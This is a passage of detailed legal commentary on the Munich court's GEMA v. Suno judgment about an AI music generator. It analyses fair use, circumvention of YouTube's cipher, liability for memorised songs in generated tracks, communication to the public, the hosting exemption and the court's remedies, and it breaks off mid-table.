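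This reasoning has a gap. Under *Warhol*, judges should examine the specific use that the claimant calls an infringement. GEMA's US claim concerned the training copies, and the chamber itself said that the outputs were only evidence for that claim. Yet it judged the purpose of the copies by the outputs. Suno had objected that isolated infringements, if there were any, could not change the basic character of the training. The chamber replied that the infringements had occurred, were serious and formed the core of the dispute, which does not really answer the objection.

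The result is easier to defend if each song is considered separately, as a judge can do because each has its own copyright. Suno's copying of "Forever Young" helped make a generator that can produce "Forever Young". But the same copy also helped the model learn how to write other synth-pop songs, and the chamber did not explain how to weigh a use with both effects. An American judge might prefer to let the composers sue over the infringing tracks without finding that the training itself infringed.

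### Does it matter how Suno got the recordings?

The chamber also counted the stream-ripping against Suno under the first factor. It called an unlawful source a weighty consideration but did not treat it as an automatic bar to fair use.

American law is less settled on whether bad faith weighs against fair use than the chamber suggests. The chamber relied on *Harper & Row*, in which a magazine had knowingly used a stolen manuscript, and attributed the opposing view to lower courts and academic writers. But in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court itself called scepticism about any role for bad faith in fair use "justifiable". The chamber cited *Google v. Oracle* on several other points but did not mention this one.

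Its use of *Bartz* is also inconsistent. In paragraph 468, it explains that the pirated books in that case had gone into a central library and had not yet been used for training, so the judge did not have to decide whether training on them would be fair. In paragraph 504, it says that he could not treat training on pirated copies as transformative because of their origin. He did say that such piracy would infringe even if the developer immediately used the copies for a transformative purpose and then discarded them. That statement strongly supports GEMA, but it was not necessary for his decision. The *Kadrey* judge expressly disagreed with it. He reasoned that the purpose of fair use analysis is to determine whether the copying was lawful, so a judge cannot assume the answer from the source of the copies.

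### Access controls and copy controls

The chamber also found that Suno had violated section 1201 of the US Copyright Act by circumventing YouTube's rolling cipher. Section 1201 prohibits circumventing a measure that controls *access* to a work. If a measure only restricts *copying*, the section prohibits trade in tools for circumventing it, but not circumvention itself. This leaves people who already have access some room to make copies that are fair use.

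Suno argued that the cipher is only a copy control, since anyone may listen to the songs on YouTube. If that is right, Suno did not violate the provision GEMA relied on.

The chamber gave three answers. First, American courts had already held several times that the cipher controls access, and the chamber cited three decisions, the latest from 2026. Second, a measure can control access without preventing it completely. Third, a rightsholder may use both access controls and copy controls.

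The first answer is the strongest, although all three decisions come from trial courts. The second would matter only if Suno's case depended on the cipher being easy to defeat. The third does not show that the cipher is both kinds of control. Suno is still contesting the point in the United States, where the record labels have brought a section 1201 claim against it.

The chamber also contradicted itself about Suno's state of mind. In discussing section 1201, it said it did not need to decide whether Suno had acted deliberately or misunderstood the law in good faith, but when it later justified the injunction, it said Suno had knowingly violated the section.

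### Creative works, copied whole

The second factor, the nature of the work, weighed against Suno because copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones, and pop songs are creative. Suno pointed out that the songs had already been published. The chamber replied that publication status is decisive only when a work is unpublished, which practically rules out fair use. The *Kadrey* judge had also decided this factor in favour of the authors, but they still lost, so it is unlikely to decide a case by itself.

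On the third factor, Suno said it had copied no more than its purpose required, because training needs complete recordings. American courts allow complete copies if they remain inside a technical process. In *Sega*, for example, a company copied entire programs to find out how to make compatible games, and the appeals court accepted this.

The chamber held that Suno's copies had not stayed internal, because the public could hear recognisable versions of the songs. It compared Suno with Google Books, which shows searchers at most three snippets of a book, each about an eighth of a page. Google permanently blocks part of every page and one whole page in ten, so that nobody can piece together a substitute for the book. The court in that case said a coherent block of 16% of a book would raise "a very different question".

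The chamber's other reason is less convincing. It said that Suno had explained why training requires complete recordings in general, but not why it needed these six songs. No developer could meet that standard, because any one song among millions is dispensable. In *Kadrey*, the judge accepted the copying of whole books because models improve with high-quality material, and he did not ask why Meta needed each title.

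### Harm to the market

The *Kadrey* judge described three ways training can harm the market for a work. The model may reproduce the work or something substantially similar. Unlicensed training may damage a market for training licences. The model may also flood the market with new works that compete with the original without closely resembling it, which is often called market dilution.

GEMA relied on the first. It defined the relevant market as music that people play and listen to, including streaming, downloads, radio and television, and expressly excluded the market for training licences. The chamber could therefore ignore Suno's extensive arguments about licensing.

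The chamber found that Suno's tracks could replace the songs. A user with a free account can obtain a recognisable version, keep it and publish it. It cited YouTube tutorials on making cover versions with Suno, including one titled "Turn Famous Songs into Cash with Suno AI Remixes LEGALLY!"

The defendant has to prove fair use, and the chamber held that Suno had not shown a lack of harm. Suno relied on a German rule of evidence to demand that GEMA disclose licence fees or revenue for each song, so that the court could see whether GEMA's income had fallen. The chamber refused because US law governs the burden of proof and, in its view, places no such duty on the claimant.

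That is correct but incomplete, because American claimants cannot rely only on the defendant failing to make its case. In *Kadrey*, Meta submitted evidence that its model had not harmed the market, the plaintiffs had no data to rebut it, and Meta won on this factor. Suno had a weaker position because, on direct substitution, it argued only that the tracks were not similar and that GEMA had needed several prompts. The *Kadrey* judge also accepted that a court may infer harm when a defendant makes an identical copy available. Suno's tracks were recognisable but not identical, so the inference is less certain here.

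One piece of evidence, a post by an investor in Suno, does not fit the argument. She wrote that she had moved most of her listening to Suno because she was tired of a streaming service. GEMA submitted the post, and the chamber used it to reject Suno's claim that people do not use the generator to listen to music. The post suggests that generated music in general competes with existing songs, which is market dilution, but it does not show that anyone listened to a copy of "Daddy Cool" instead of the original.

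### One prompt in four, or one in 176

Suno objected that GEMA had needed many attempts to obtain the tracks. The chamber replied in paragraph 527 that the generator had about 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024, so the effect on the market would be considerable even if only one in four or one in 176 prompts produced a substantially similar song.

The rates of one in four for "Mambo No. 5" and one in 176 for "Atemlos" come from GEMA's test, in which every prompt contained a song's complete lyrics. If each of the 2.21 million visitors in October 2024 had entered one prompt, these rates would give 552,500 or about 12,600 infringing tracks. But the rates don't measure how often other prompts, such as a request for a birthday song for a colleague, lead to infringing tracks.

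The result therefore depends on how many visitors enter the lyrics of the song in question. If each of them does so once, the monthly totals are as follows:

| Share of visitors entering the song's lyrics | Prompts | Tracks at 1 in 176 | Tracks at 1 in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,210,000 | 12,557 | 552,500 |
| 1% | 22,100 | 126 | 5,525 |
| 0.1% | 2,210 | 13 | 553 |
| 0.01% | 221 | 1 | 55 |

Even 0.1% is probably high for one German Schlager on a service used worldwide. At that share, Suno would have produced about 13 recognisable versions of "Atemlos" in the month, which would hardly affect the song's income.

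The success rates are uncertain too. If GEMA's other prompts also produced infringing tracks, as it says, the true rate for "Atemlos" could be far above one in 176. Four attempts at "Mambo No. 5" are too few to estimate a rate. The tutorials show that some people enter existing lyrics, but not how many. Suno could presumably have searched its records for prompts containing well-known lyrics, so the chamber could fairly hold the lack of such evidence against Suno.

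The calculation also describes October 2024. The judgment mentions a Reddit user who was surprised to get an error message after entering original lyrics in February 2025, which suggests that Suno had added a filter by then.

The chamber mentioned a better argument in the same paragraph. Under *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a judge must ask what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became unrestricted and widespread. If every music service could train on hit songs and release recognisable versions of them, composers would very likely lose income. This argument does not depend on Suno's traffic in any one month, and the decision would have been stronger without an estimate of it.

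### Weighing the factors

The chamber found that all four factors weighed against Suno and saw no reason to relax the test for a new technology. It said developers can take licences, and quoted the *Kadrey* judge, who dismissed as "nonsense" the idea that having to pay for training data would stop the development of language models.

The factors were not fully independent, because the chamber relied on the generated tracks for several of them. Given those tracks, it found that the copying had the same purpose as the originals, that the copies were not part of a protected technical process, and that the tracks substituted for the originals on the market. It also cited the tracks under the second factor as proof that Suno had used the songs' creative elements. Without the tracks, Suno would probably have won on purpose and market harm, as Anthropic and Meta did.

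### The American test for an injunction

A finding of infringement does not automatically lead to a court order in the United States. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test US courts also apply to copyright, the claimant must satisfy four conditions. The chamber found that GEMA had met all of them:

- **Irreparable harm.** Nobody can undo the unlicensed use, and GEMA does not know how many similar tracks other users have generated, so the damage is hard to calculate.
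- **Money is not enough.** Damages compensate for the past but do not prevent future use.
- **The balance of hardships.** The continuing infringement burdens the composers more than an injunction burdens Suno, which could take a licence.
- **The public interest.** Other companies can still offer music generators that are licensed or do not infringe.

Suno argued that a German court lacked the factual basis to apply this fairness test. The chamber replied that German judges regularly make similar assessments, such as when deciding whether an injunction in a patent case would be disproportionate.

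GEMA's willingness to license makes the second condition harder to meet, because a judge might conclude that money can compensate it for the use. The chamber answered that a licence also settles terms such as duration, territory and type of use, which damages do not. This is a fair point, and in *eBay* the Supreme Court rejected a general rule that a willing licensor cannot obtain an injunction.

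The larger problem is that the American injunction would not stop the main harm the chamber described, which was the continued use of the existing models and the tracks they might generate. The injunction prohibits new copies of the songs for training in the United States. Suno had also argued that there was nothing left to prohibit because the training was over. Under American case law, however, a defendant who stops voluntarily must show clearly that the conduct will not recur, and Suno had not done so.

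### The record labels' cases

An American court has yet to decide whether Suno's training was fair use. The three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in Massachusetts and its competitor Udio in New York in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies that November. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reported in September that Suno was training on licensed music under its partnership with Warner.

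The American Federation of Musicians has sued Warner and Universal over money from their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

Universal and Sony are still suing Suno. The first case covers 560 recordings. When the labels tried to add more, the judge told them to bring a parallel case, and on 18 September 2026 they filed one over another 60,202 recordings (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so damages in the second case could theoretically reach about $9 billion. The labels also accuse Suno of finding a roundabout way to train its newer v6 models on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026).

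In its answer in the second case, Suno admits that it took training audio from YouTube with a program called yt-dlp, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). The undisputed facts in Munich do not include this detail. Besides fair use, Suno pleads copyright misuse, a defence against owners who try to extend their rights beyond what copyright allows.

On 30 October, Suno asked the judge to pause the second case until he rules on fair use in the first. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) lists three questions that Suno says the first case may settle: whether the training was fair use, whether market dilution counts as harm, and whether section 1201 covers the rolling cipher. The deadline for motions that could decide the first case is 22 June 2027, so a ruling is unlikely before the second half of that year.

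The ruling may not test the chamber's main argument, because the labels own different rights. US copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds and does not prevent anyone from making a new recording that imitates them, however closely. A generated track that reproduces the tune of "Forever Young" with a new voice and new instruments can infringe the composers' copyright without infringing the record company's. Recognisable outputs are therefore less useful to the labels than they were to GEMA, and the labels have more reason to rely on market dilution and the circumvention of the cipher.

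Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that Sony has also filed a second suit in New York over thousands of recordings, after the court refused to let it expand the first.

### The first appeal ruling

On 29 September 2026, two months after the Munich judgment, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a February 2025 decision in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* that Ross's AI training was not fair use. Ross had trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' database Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the ruling as the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use.

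The chamber had not discussed that earlier decision, although it would have helped GEMA. It presented *Bartz* and *Kadrey* as the two American rulings on AI training. Jenner & Block's *Use of copyrighted works in AI training is not fair use* explains that the trial judge found no new purpose because Ross had used Thomson Reuters' headnotes to build a competitor to Westlaw. Ross lost even though its tool answered users' questions with passages from judicial opinions and did not reproduce the headnotes.

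A judge who follows *Ross* could reject fair use, as the chamber did, but on the broader ground that Suno trained on pop songs to make a product that supplies people with pop songs. The judge would not need to examine any generated tracks. The chamber did not go that far, because it accepted that training a music generator can be transformative.

The ruling's reach is disputed. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026), written before the hearing, lists three differences between Ross's case and the lawsuits against companies such as OpenAI: Ross's tool did not generate content, the headnotes were not very creative, and Ross competed directly with the headnotes' owner. The first difference weakens the comparison with Suno, but the second makes Suno's position worse, since songs are much more creative than headnotes. The effect of the third depends on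 whether generated songs compete with existing ones.

The Third Circuit called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, which suggests the court did not intend to write special rules for AI. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders. By contrast, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. The decision does not bind courts in Massachusetts or California, which are in other circuits.

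Another Third Circuit decision, *ASTM v. UpCodes*, is less favourable to the chamber's reasoning. On 7 April 2026, the court found that a website was probably making fair use of technical standards that it had republished word for word. The standards formed part of building codes, and the website's purpose was to tell people what the law is. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit probes fair use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* says the result depended on the standards body's failure to prove that the website had taken over its market. The case would not help Suno much on the first factor, because Suno's tracks do not serve a comparable public purpose. On the fourth factor, however, an American judge who followed *UpCodes* would probably want evidence that listeners had chosen generated tracks over the originals. The chamber did not require such evidence from GEMA.

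## Who is liable when a user generates a protected song?

GEMA's staff and lawyers typed the prompts that produced the six tracks, so Suno argued that they alone were responsible for any resemblance to the songs. LG München I disagreed in paragraphs 368 to 410. It held that Suno had copied the songs in the tracks and communicated them to the public. It also held that Suno had communicated the songs by offering its model and generator in Germany, whatever users did with them.

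### Who makes the copy?

The chamber applied the criminal-law rules on perpetrators and accomplices to decide who had copied the tracks onto the edge servers and into the memory of users' devices. The Federal Court of Justice had applied the same rules in *Manhattan Bridge* (2024). Under these rules, whoever technically brings about a copy has made it, and a perpetrator is someone with control over the act (*Tatherrschaft*).

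The user of a music generator decides whether to produce a track, but the model largely determines the melody. The chamber gave decisive weight to the melody. Suno had chosen the songs as training data, designed the model's architecture, trained the model and offered it to the public, and was responsible for its memorisation of the songs. GEMA's prompts started the process but did not shape the music, and the chamber did not regard someone who merely triggers a copy as its maker.

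Suno's subscription terms fit this view, although the chamber did not mention them here. Suno grants subscribers rights to use the tracks they request, which would make little sense if the subscribers alone had made those tracks.

Suno compared its model to equipment that customers use to make private copies. Internet radio recorders are online services that record broadcasts on request, and German courts treat the user as the maker of the recordings. The chamber replied that Suno's model is not a recording device. The distinction is sound, because a recorder contains no music until the customer chooses a broadcast, whereas Suno's model already contained the songs. The chamber also distinguished Suno from online marketplaces, whose operators do not determine what sellers put in their listings.

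EU law might require a different test, since the InfoSoc Directive fully harmonises the reproduction right. The EU Court of Justice has only considered who makes a copy in cases about private copying. In *Ocilion* (2023), a case about a television recording service, it looked at whether a company gives an indefinite number of people access to a copy for commercial purposes. The chamber held that Suno would be responsible under that approach too.

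The chamber's reasons apply to Suno because it both trained the model and ran the service. A firm that builds a music generator on someone else's model controls access to the songs, but it did not choose the training data or cause the memorisation. The chamber did not say which of these factors is essential.

### When might the user be responsible?

The chamber accepted that a provider could lose control over the act if a user provokes the output. It had in mind users who steer the result by repeatedly changing their instructions with suggestive or evaluative details. GEMA's side, by contrast, had entered the same words each time.

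The source of the melody is a useful guide to how this reasoning might apply to other prompts. The chamber decided only the first of these examples:

| What the user enters | Where the melody comes from | Who is probably responsible for the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics, title and a general style | The model | The provider |
| A recording of the song | The user | The user, possibly together with the provider |
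| Notes and chords, corrected until the tune matches | Mainly the user | The user |
| Sound-alike lyrics that get past a filter | The model | Unclear |

The last example is the hardest to decide. The nonsense lyrics that Roh and colleagues entered contained no melody, which suggests that the provider is responsible. But someone who deliberately evades a safeguard also resembles the user the chamber described as provoking an infringement.

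GEMA's side wanted the generator to reproduce the songs, but the chamber did not treat this intention as decisive. That is reasonable, since someone who picks a song on a jukebox also wants to hear it but does not supply the music. Simmons & Simmons advise rightsholders to collect repeatable outputs without using suggestive or over-engineered prompts.

Reed Smith (2026) says the ruling makes the provider liable and not the user. This is correct for the copies the generator made in response to GEMA's prompts, but not as a general rule. A user who publishes a recognisable version of "Daddy Cool" on another website performs a separate act, and the composer could sue the user over it.

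In its reasons on fair use, the chamber added that Suno would also be a direct infringer under US law because it had made a "material contribution" to the tracks. This is doubtful, because American courts generally use that phrase when holding one party liable for another's infringement. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), an appeals court held that customers who pressed "record" made the copies on a cable company's remote video recorder, even though the company also supplied the programmes. The chamber did not have to settle the question, because GEMA had not sued over the tracks under US law.

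### Why the on-demand claim failed

GEMA's main claim about communication to the public relied on the making-available right in section 19a of the German Copyright Act. The court rejected it because a user who may have to enter the same prompt up to 176 times does not choose when the song appears.

Suno limits free accounts to ten songs a day, so repeating the whole test for "Atemlos" on one would take 36 days. The four prompts for "Mambo No. 5" would fit into one day, and each takes only seconds. The chamber nevertheless treated all six songs alike, although having to make four attempts would hardly stop someone from hearing a song when they want to.

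The claim failed largely for lack of evidence. GEMA said its other prompts had produced infringing tracks too, but Suno disputed this in detail and GEMA did not submit those tracks. The additional recordings it submitted were of songs outside the lawsuit. In the OpenAI case, where GEMA had filed several outputs for each song's lyrics, the same chamber found that OpenAI had made the lyrics available on demand. In a future case, a rightsholder could submit every recording a prompt produced, so that the court could count the matches.

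### An act of communication

GEMA's alternative claim relied on section 15(2), which lists forms of communication to the public only as examples. Article 3 of the InfoSoc Directive protects communication to the public more generally, so German judges must also recognise forms that section 15(2) does not list. Article 3 requires both an act of communication and a public.

The first requires only that people can access the work, even if nobody does. The chamber held that Suno completed the act when it gave users online access to the generator. It relied partly on Article 8 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty, which the directive implements. Relying on it is awkward because the part of Article 8 about offering works online refers to access at a time the user chooses, which GEMA had just failed to prove.

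*SGAE* (2006), which the chamber also cited, is better support. The EU court held that a hotel communicates programmes by distributing the television signal to its rooms, whether or not guests switch on their sets. Guests cannot choose when a channel shows a programme, so the possibility of access can be enough even when the service is not on demand.

Suno argued that it could be liable only if it had played a central role and acted deliberately. The EU court applies these criteria to companies that help others to communicate works, such as the operators of file-sharing platforms. The chamber considered them unnecessary because Suno's own model supplied the content, so Suno had communicated the songs itself. The chamber cited *Ocilion* in support, although the EU court held in that case that supplying hardware and software for recording television was not communication to the public. Ocilion's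 equipment did not come with programmes already stored in it, however, and this difference helps the chamber's argument.

The chamber also found, in the alternative, that Suno met the stricter criteria. Suno's central role is easy to accept, because users could not have obtained the songs from the generator if its model had not memorised them. The evidence that it acted deliberately is weaker. The chamber relied on three things:

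- Experts had known about memorisation since at least 2021, when Carlini and others published their study of it.
- Online tutorials and forum posts showed that people used Suno to make cover versions from existing lyrics.
- Suno had knowingly bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher to get its training data.

The 2021 study was about a language model, so a developer could know of it without realising that its own music generator had memorised "Big in Japan". Bypassing the cipher shows how Suno obtained the songs, but not that it expected users to receive them. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the EU court held that a platform's general knowledge of illegal uploads was not enough to make it liable. A court could still be stricter with Suno, which chose its training data, than with a platform that does not choose what its users upload.

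### A large enough and new public

A public consists of an indefinite and fairly large number of potential recipients. In *GEMA* (2024), a dispute about television sets in rented flats, the EU court said that judges should count people who have access one after another as well as at the same time. Anyone could use Suno's generator after registering for free, so the chamber readily found that the potential audience was large enough.

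Suno objected that the same prompt did not reliably produce the same result. The chamber answered that a service as popular as Suno reaches a public even if only one prompt in 176 produces a similar song. The chamber's argument is stronger here than it was for market harm under US law, because the number of people who could obtain a song matters more than the number who did.

The composers had presumably allowed people to hear their songs on YouTube. When a work is already online with permission, a further communication of it counts as a communication to the public only if it uses a different technical means or reaches a new public, meaning people the rightsholder did not have in mind when authorising the first communication. GEMA argued that Suno met both conditions, and the chamber relied on the second.

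The chamber reasoned that someone who permits a work on one website is not addressing the users of every other website. The EU court had taken the same view in *Cordoba* (2018), where a school had posted a photograph that was already freely accessible on a travel site. The chamber considered the case for a new public even stronger when a company offers the work through an AI model. This reasoning is among the easiest parts of the ruling to defend, because permission to stream a song does not imply permission to build it into a music generator.

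### Do these findings fit together?

In paragraph 277, LG München I says that users could make the songs audible "without difficulty". In paragraph 316, it says that up to 176 prompts are too many for access at a time of the user's choice. Both statements concern the same tests, but the chamber was applying different legal requirements:

| Legal question | What the chamber required | Effect of needing many prompts |
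|---|---|---|
| Is the song in the model a copy? | Someone can perceive it, even if only with special knowledge or access | None, since one successful track is enough |
| Did Suno communicate it to the public? | Many people have the possibility of hearing it | None, at least for a popular service |
| Did Suno make it available on demand? | People can hear it when they choose | The claim fails |

These results are logically compatible. A radio station communicates songs to the public even though its listeners cannot choose when it plays them. But a station sends each song to its whole audience, while Suno sends a song only after someone enters a prompt that generates it. By offering the model, Suno therefore gave the public only a chance of obtaining the songs.

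The chamber did not say how small that chance may be. By referring to Suno's popularity, it also implied that a large company might communicate a song by offering a model, while a small company offering the same model might not. That would be strange if both services were equally open to everyone. A clearer rule would require a reasonable prospect that a user who wants the song will get it. "Mambo No. 5" would probably meet it, but GEMA would need to submit more of its recordings to show that "Atemlos" does.

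The separate finding on the six tracks avoids this problem because Suno delivered the music. However, it delivered each track to one person on GEMA's side, and nobody else could play an unpublished track without its direct link. The chamber responded by counting everyone who could use the generator, so it treated the *song* as reaching a public even though a particular recording did not. This again raises the question of how easily those other people could obtain the song.

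The finding that Suno is liable for copying is more secure than the two findings on communication to the public, because the reproduction right does not require a public. If a higher court rejected both of those findings, Suno could still be liable for the copies on the edge servers and users' devices. The chamber did not decide whether the tracks also distorted the songs in breach of the composers' moral rights, because GEMA had already won on other grounds.

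### Terms of use and lyric filters

Suno's terms prohibit users from entering protected material and from generating tracks that could infringe other people's rights. Suno called these terms an effective safeguard, but the chamber did not discuss them when it decided who was responsible for the tracks.

The court's reasoning gives Suno's terms of use little weight. A user who breaks the terms may be liable to Suno, but the breach does not change where the melody came from. If Suno had enforced the terms, they might have helped it show that it had not acted deliberately. The tutorials and forum posts suggest that many users ignored them.

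Suno told the court that, besides its lyric filter, it had limits on artist names and audio uploads and a procedure for reporting infringing tracks. GEMA replied that these measures were not in place when it sued in January 2025. The Reddit post of February 2025 about a new error message is consistent with GEMA's account. The chamber used the post against Suno, as evidence that users had been entering original lyrics.

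The chamber directly considered the safeguards only under US law, and said the generator had produced infringing tracks despite them. Under German law, a later filter cannot undo an earlier infringement or remove the presumption that it will be repeated.

The chamber accepted in paragraph 278 that a song may be too hard to retrieve to count as publicly accessible. A provider whose filter worked from the start might therefore avoid liability for communicating the song to the public, though not for the copy in the model. The filter would have to block sound-alike lyrics as well as exact wording.

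### Temporary copies

Suno argued that the copies on the edge servers and users' devices were lawful under section 44a. This exception covers temporary copies that are an essential part of a technical process and have no independent economic significance. The copies must also serve either to transmit a work between third parties through an intermediary or to enable a lawful use.

The chamber held that the copies had economic significance. They let users listen while the generator was still working, which met customers' expectations, encouraged them to stay and so increased Suno's profits. This reason is too broad on its own, because any streaming service also pleases customers by storing a few seconds of a song in advance so that it plays smoothly. In *FAPL/Murphy*, the EU court accepted temporary copies in a satellite decoder and on a television screen because they had no economic value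 beyond reception of the broadcast.

The chamber's other reason is stronger. Suno was not an intermediary passing an unchanged work from one person to another, and the use was not lawful, because the tracks themselves infringed the right of communication to the public. In *Stichting Brein* (2017), a case about a media player sold with links to pirated films, the EU court similarly refused to apply the exception to temporary copies made while streaming from an unlawful source.

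### The hosting exemption

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, companies that store information provided by their users are not liable for illegal content they don't know about, as long as they act quickly once they learn of it. Suno claimed this protection, describing itself as a platform for user-generated content.

The chamber did not decide whether Article 6 can prevent an injunction, because it considered the tracks Suno's own content. Users had provided the prompts, but Suno's model had generated the music. The chamber followed the EU court's distinction between neutral and active operators and found that Suno had played an active role.

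Suno also relied on Article 6(3), a special rule under which online marketplaces can lose the exemption if consumers would think the marketplace was the seller. Suno inferred that other hosting services keep the exemption even for content they have adopted as their own. The chamber rejected this inference because the EU court does not use adoption of content as a criterion.

This reasoning would exclude most generated content from the exemption, because a generative model always contributes something the user did not supply. It does not settle how Article 6 applies to the separate music service where Suno's users can publish their tracks. Publishing there looks more like ordinary hosting, because the user decides to make a track public and Suno stores it. But Suno's model generated the track, so a court would have to decide whether a user can "provide" Suno with something that Suno made.

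## What must Suno do, and is the ruling in force?

LG München I ordered Suno to stop using the six songs, to disclose its revenue from four of them, and to pay damages for those four in an amount still to be determined. It did not order Suno to take a licence or delete its training data. GEMA can enforce the orders before the judgment is final, but only if it first provides security, which would help compensate Suno if a higher court overturned the judgment.

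| Order | Songs | Period or deadline | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop copying the songs in the United States to train music generators | Six | None | €150,000 |
| Stop storing them in models in Germany | Six | None | €150,000 |
| Stop communicating them to the public by offering the model or generator in Germany | Six | None | €150,000 |
| Stop copying and communicating altered versions | Six | None | €150,000 |
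| Disclose the infringing acts and the revenue from them | Four | German acts since 1 July 2023; US training without a start date | €70,000, together with the next order |
| Compensate GEMA for its losses | Four | As for disclosure | See above |
| Pay for a notice in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national newspaper | – | Within six weeks after the judgment becomes final | €10,000 |
| Refund €5,049.70 in lawyers' fees for the warning letter | – | Interest since 30 July 2025 | 110% of the amount |
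| Pay the costs of the lawsuit | – | None | 110% of the amount |

Enforcing all four parts of the injunction requires €600,000 in security, but GEMA can enforce each part separately. Suno must pay all the costs of the lawsuit, even though GEMA lost on the making-available right, because German law lets a court disregard a minor defeat.

The chamber found the warning letter specific enough, rejecting Suno's objection that it was too superficial to trace the alleged infringements. It added that a recipient who still has doubts must ask for evidence. The chamber also allowed GEMA to place a quarter-page notice in the business section of a newspaper's weekend edition. Suno thought this unnecessary because the public already knew about the case, but the chamber held that the ruling matters to every author whose work developers use for training. GEMA may place the notice only once the judgment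 is final, so the €10,000 security for enforcing this order earlier has no obvious use.

### Fines for future breaches

The court can fine Suno up to €250,000 for each breach of the injunction. PPC Land's headline about a €250,000 penalty refers to this possible fine, since the judgment imposed none. The court can also order Suno's managers detained for up to six months. For either penalty, GEMA would have to apply to the Regional Court and prove that Suno had culpably breached the order. Any fine would go to the state.

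Suno argued that terms such as "in part", "altered versions" and "parameters or other data structures" made the injunction too vague. The chamber replied that Suno could tell from the infringements already found what else the order prohibits, and that GEMA should not need a new lawsuit for every variation. The order names versions 3.5 and 4 as examples of what Suno must not do again, so it would probably also cover a later version that retained "Forever Young".

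### What are four songs worth?

Suno must give GEMA an organised list of its infringing acts, their number and extent, and its revenue from them. The start date for the German acts is 1 July 2023, and Suno released its first test version that month.

Revenue figures will not determine the damages, because customers pay for the generator, not for particular songs. If a court divided a year's revenue of $300 million equally among 10 million training recordings, the four songs would account for $120. German law also lets a rightsholder claim its own losses or a reasonable licence fee, and a fee for four hits could be much higher. The amount may therefore be as difficult to resolve as liability.

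Liability for damages in Germany requires fault. The chamber found Suno at least negligent, because anyone who uses a protected work must carefully check that they have the right to do so. It added that Suno had known about memorisation in its models. Suno denied this, and the chamber's earlier reasoning showed only that experts had known of the phenomenon since 2021. But negligence does not require actual knowledge, and US law does not require fault.

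To order Suno to disclose figures on its American training, the court had to close an unusual gap between German and American law. In an American lawsuit, GEMA could have obtained the figures through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, but German courts do not apply American procedure. German law also provides a right to such information, but as part of its copyright law, which does not govern acts in the United States. Applying these rules strictly would have left GEMA without the figures, even though both countries' laws provide a way to get them.

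To close this gap, the chamber applied the German principle of good faith by analogy. Suno argued that courts may do this only when the foreign law would have judges investigate the facts themselves, but the chamber cited German decisions that had gone further. The chamber's solution is moderate because GEMA gets the information it needs to calculate damages, but not the broad access to internal documents that discovery can provide.

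### Why the Alphaville songs are missing

The orders on disclosure and damages do not cover "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan" because only two of the three co-authors, Marian Gold and Bernhard Lloyd, signed supplementary agreements. Under section 8 of the German Copyright Act, the right to exploit a joint work belongs to all its authors together, so two of them could not give GEMA exclusive AI rights.

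Each co-author may nevertheless act alone against an infringer. The chamber reasoned that Gold and Lloyd, in trying to transfer their rights, had at least authorised GEMA to seek an injunction for them. Suno objected that this would harm the absent co-author, but the chamber replied that the claim was against an outsider, not him. Damages would have been more complicated, because a co-author may demand payment only to all the authors jointly.

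GEMA also obtained an express authorisation from Gold and Lloyd, with signatures dated between 24 February and 2 March 2026, a week before the hearing. The chamber held that this authorisation would have been enough even if the earlier agreements had been invalid. For the American claim, it relied on *Tempo Music v. Miley Cyrus* (2025), a California decision that lets co-authors sue separately and transfer that right.

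### The other challenges to GEMA's rights

The agreement for "Daddy Cool" depended on a power of attorney the composer signed in July 2022. Its terms made it effective only together with a medical certificate. The chamber decided that this condition applied to illness, not death. That is a generous reading, but the chamber also relied on the composer's intent.

The witness testified at the hearing that the composer had wanted two trusted people to keep his life's work together, and that a planned heart operation had prompted the document. The witness was one of those two people, so his testimony supported his own authority to sign. He also confirmed that the composer had written the music alone, although the witness had been a child at the time and had met the composer only in 1990. The chamber found him credible and noted that GEMA's database named the same composer. Suno offered no concrete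 facts to the contrary.

For "Mambo No. 5", the signatories had used three versions of the agreement that divided the income differently. Two versions named Pérez Prado's heir as a party, but the heir never signed. The chamber held that the signatories had clearly wanted GEMA to sue over the chorus whether or not everyone joined. It left the division of income to be settled later by interpreting the agreements.

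Suno also suspected that GEMA had transferred its rights to other organisations. It pointed to International Copyright Enterprise, which licenses the online repertoires of GEMA and two other societies across Europe, and to the Harry Fox Agency in the United States. The chamber found that International Copyright Enterprise acts in the societies' names without acquiring their rights. It accepted GEMA's account that the Harry Fox Agency only passes on licensing offers that GEMA can accept.

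GEMA had argued that its standard contracts already covered AI. The chamber did not have to decide this, because it based GEMA's rights on the supplementary agreements, which the parties had drafted for this dispute. This limits the ruling's value for the rest of the repertoire, because for a song without such an agreement, another defendant could still argue that the author never transferred the AI rights. GEMA says the court agreed that Suno should pay for the systematic use of its repertoire, but the orders concern six songs.

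### What would compliance take?

The orders do not prescribe a technical solution. On the chamber's reasoning, the main options would have these effects:

| Measure | Storage in Germany | Offer to users in Germany | New training in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
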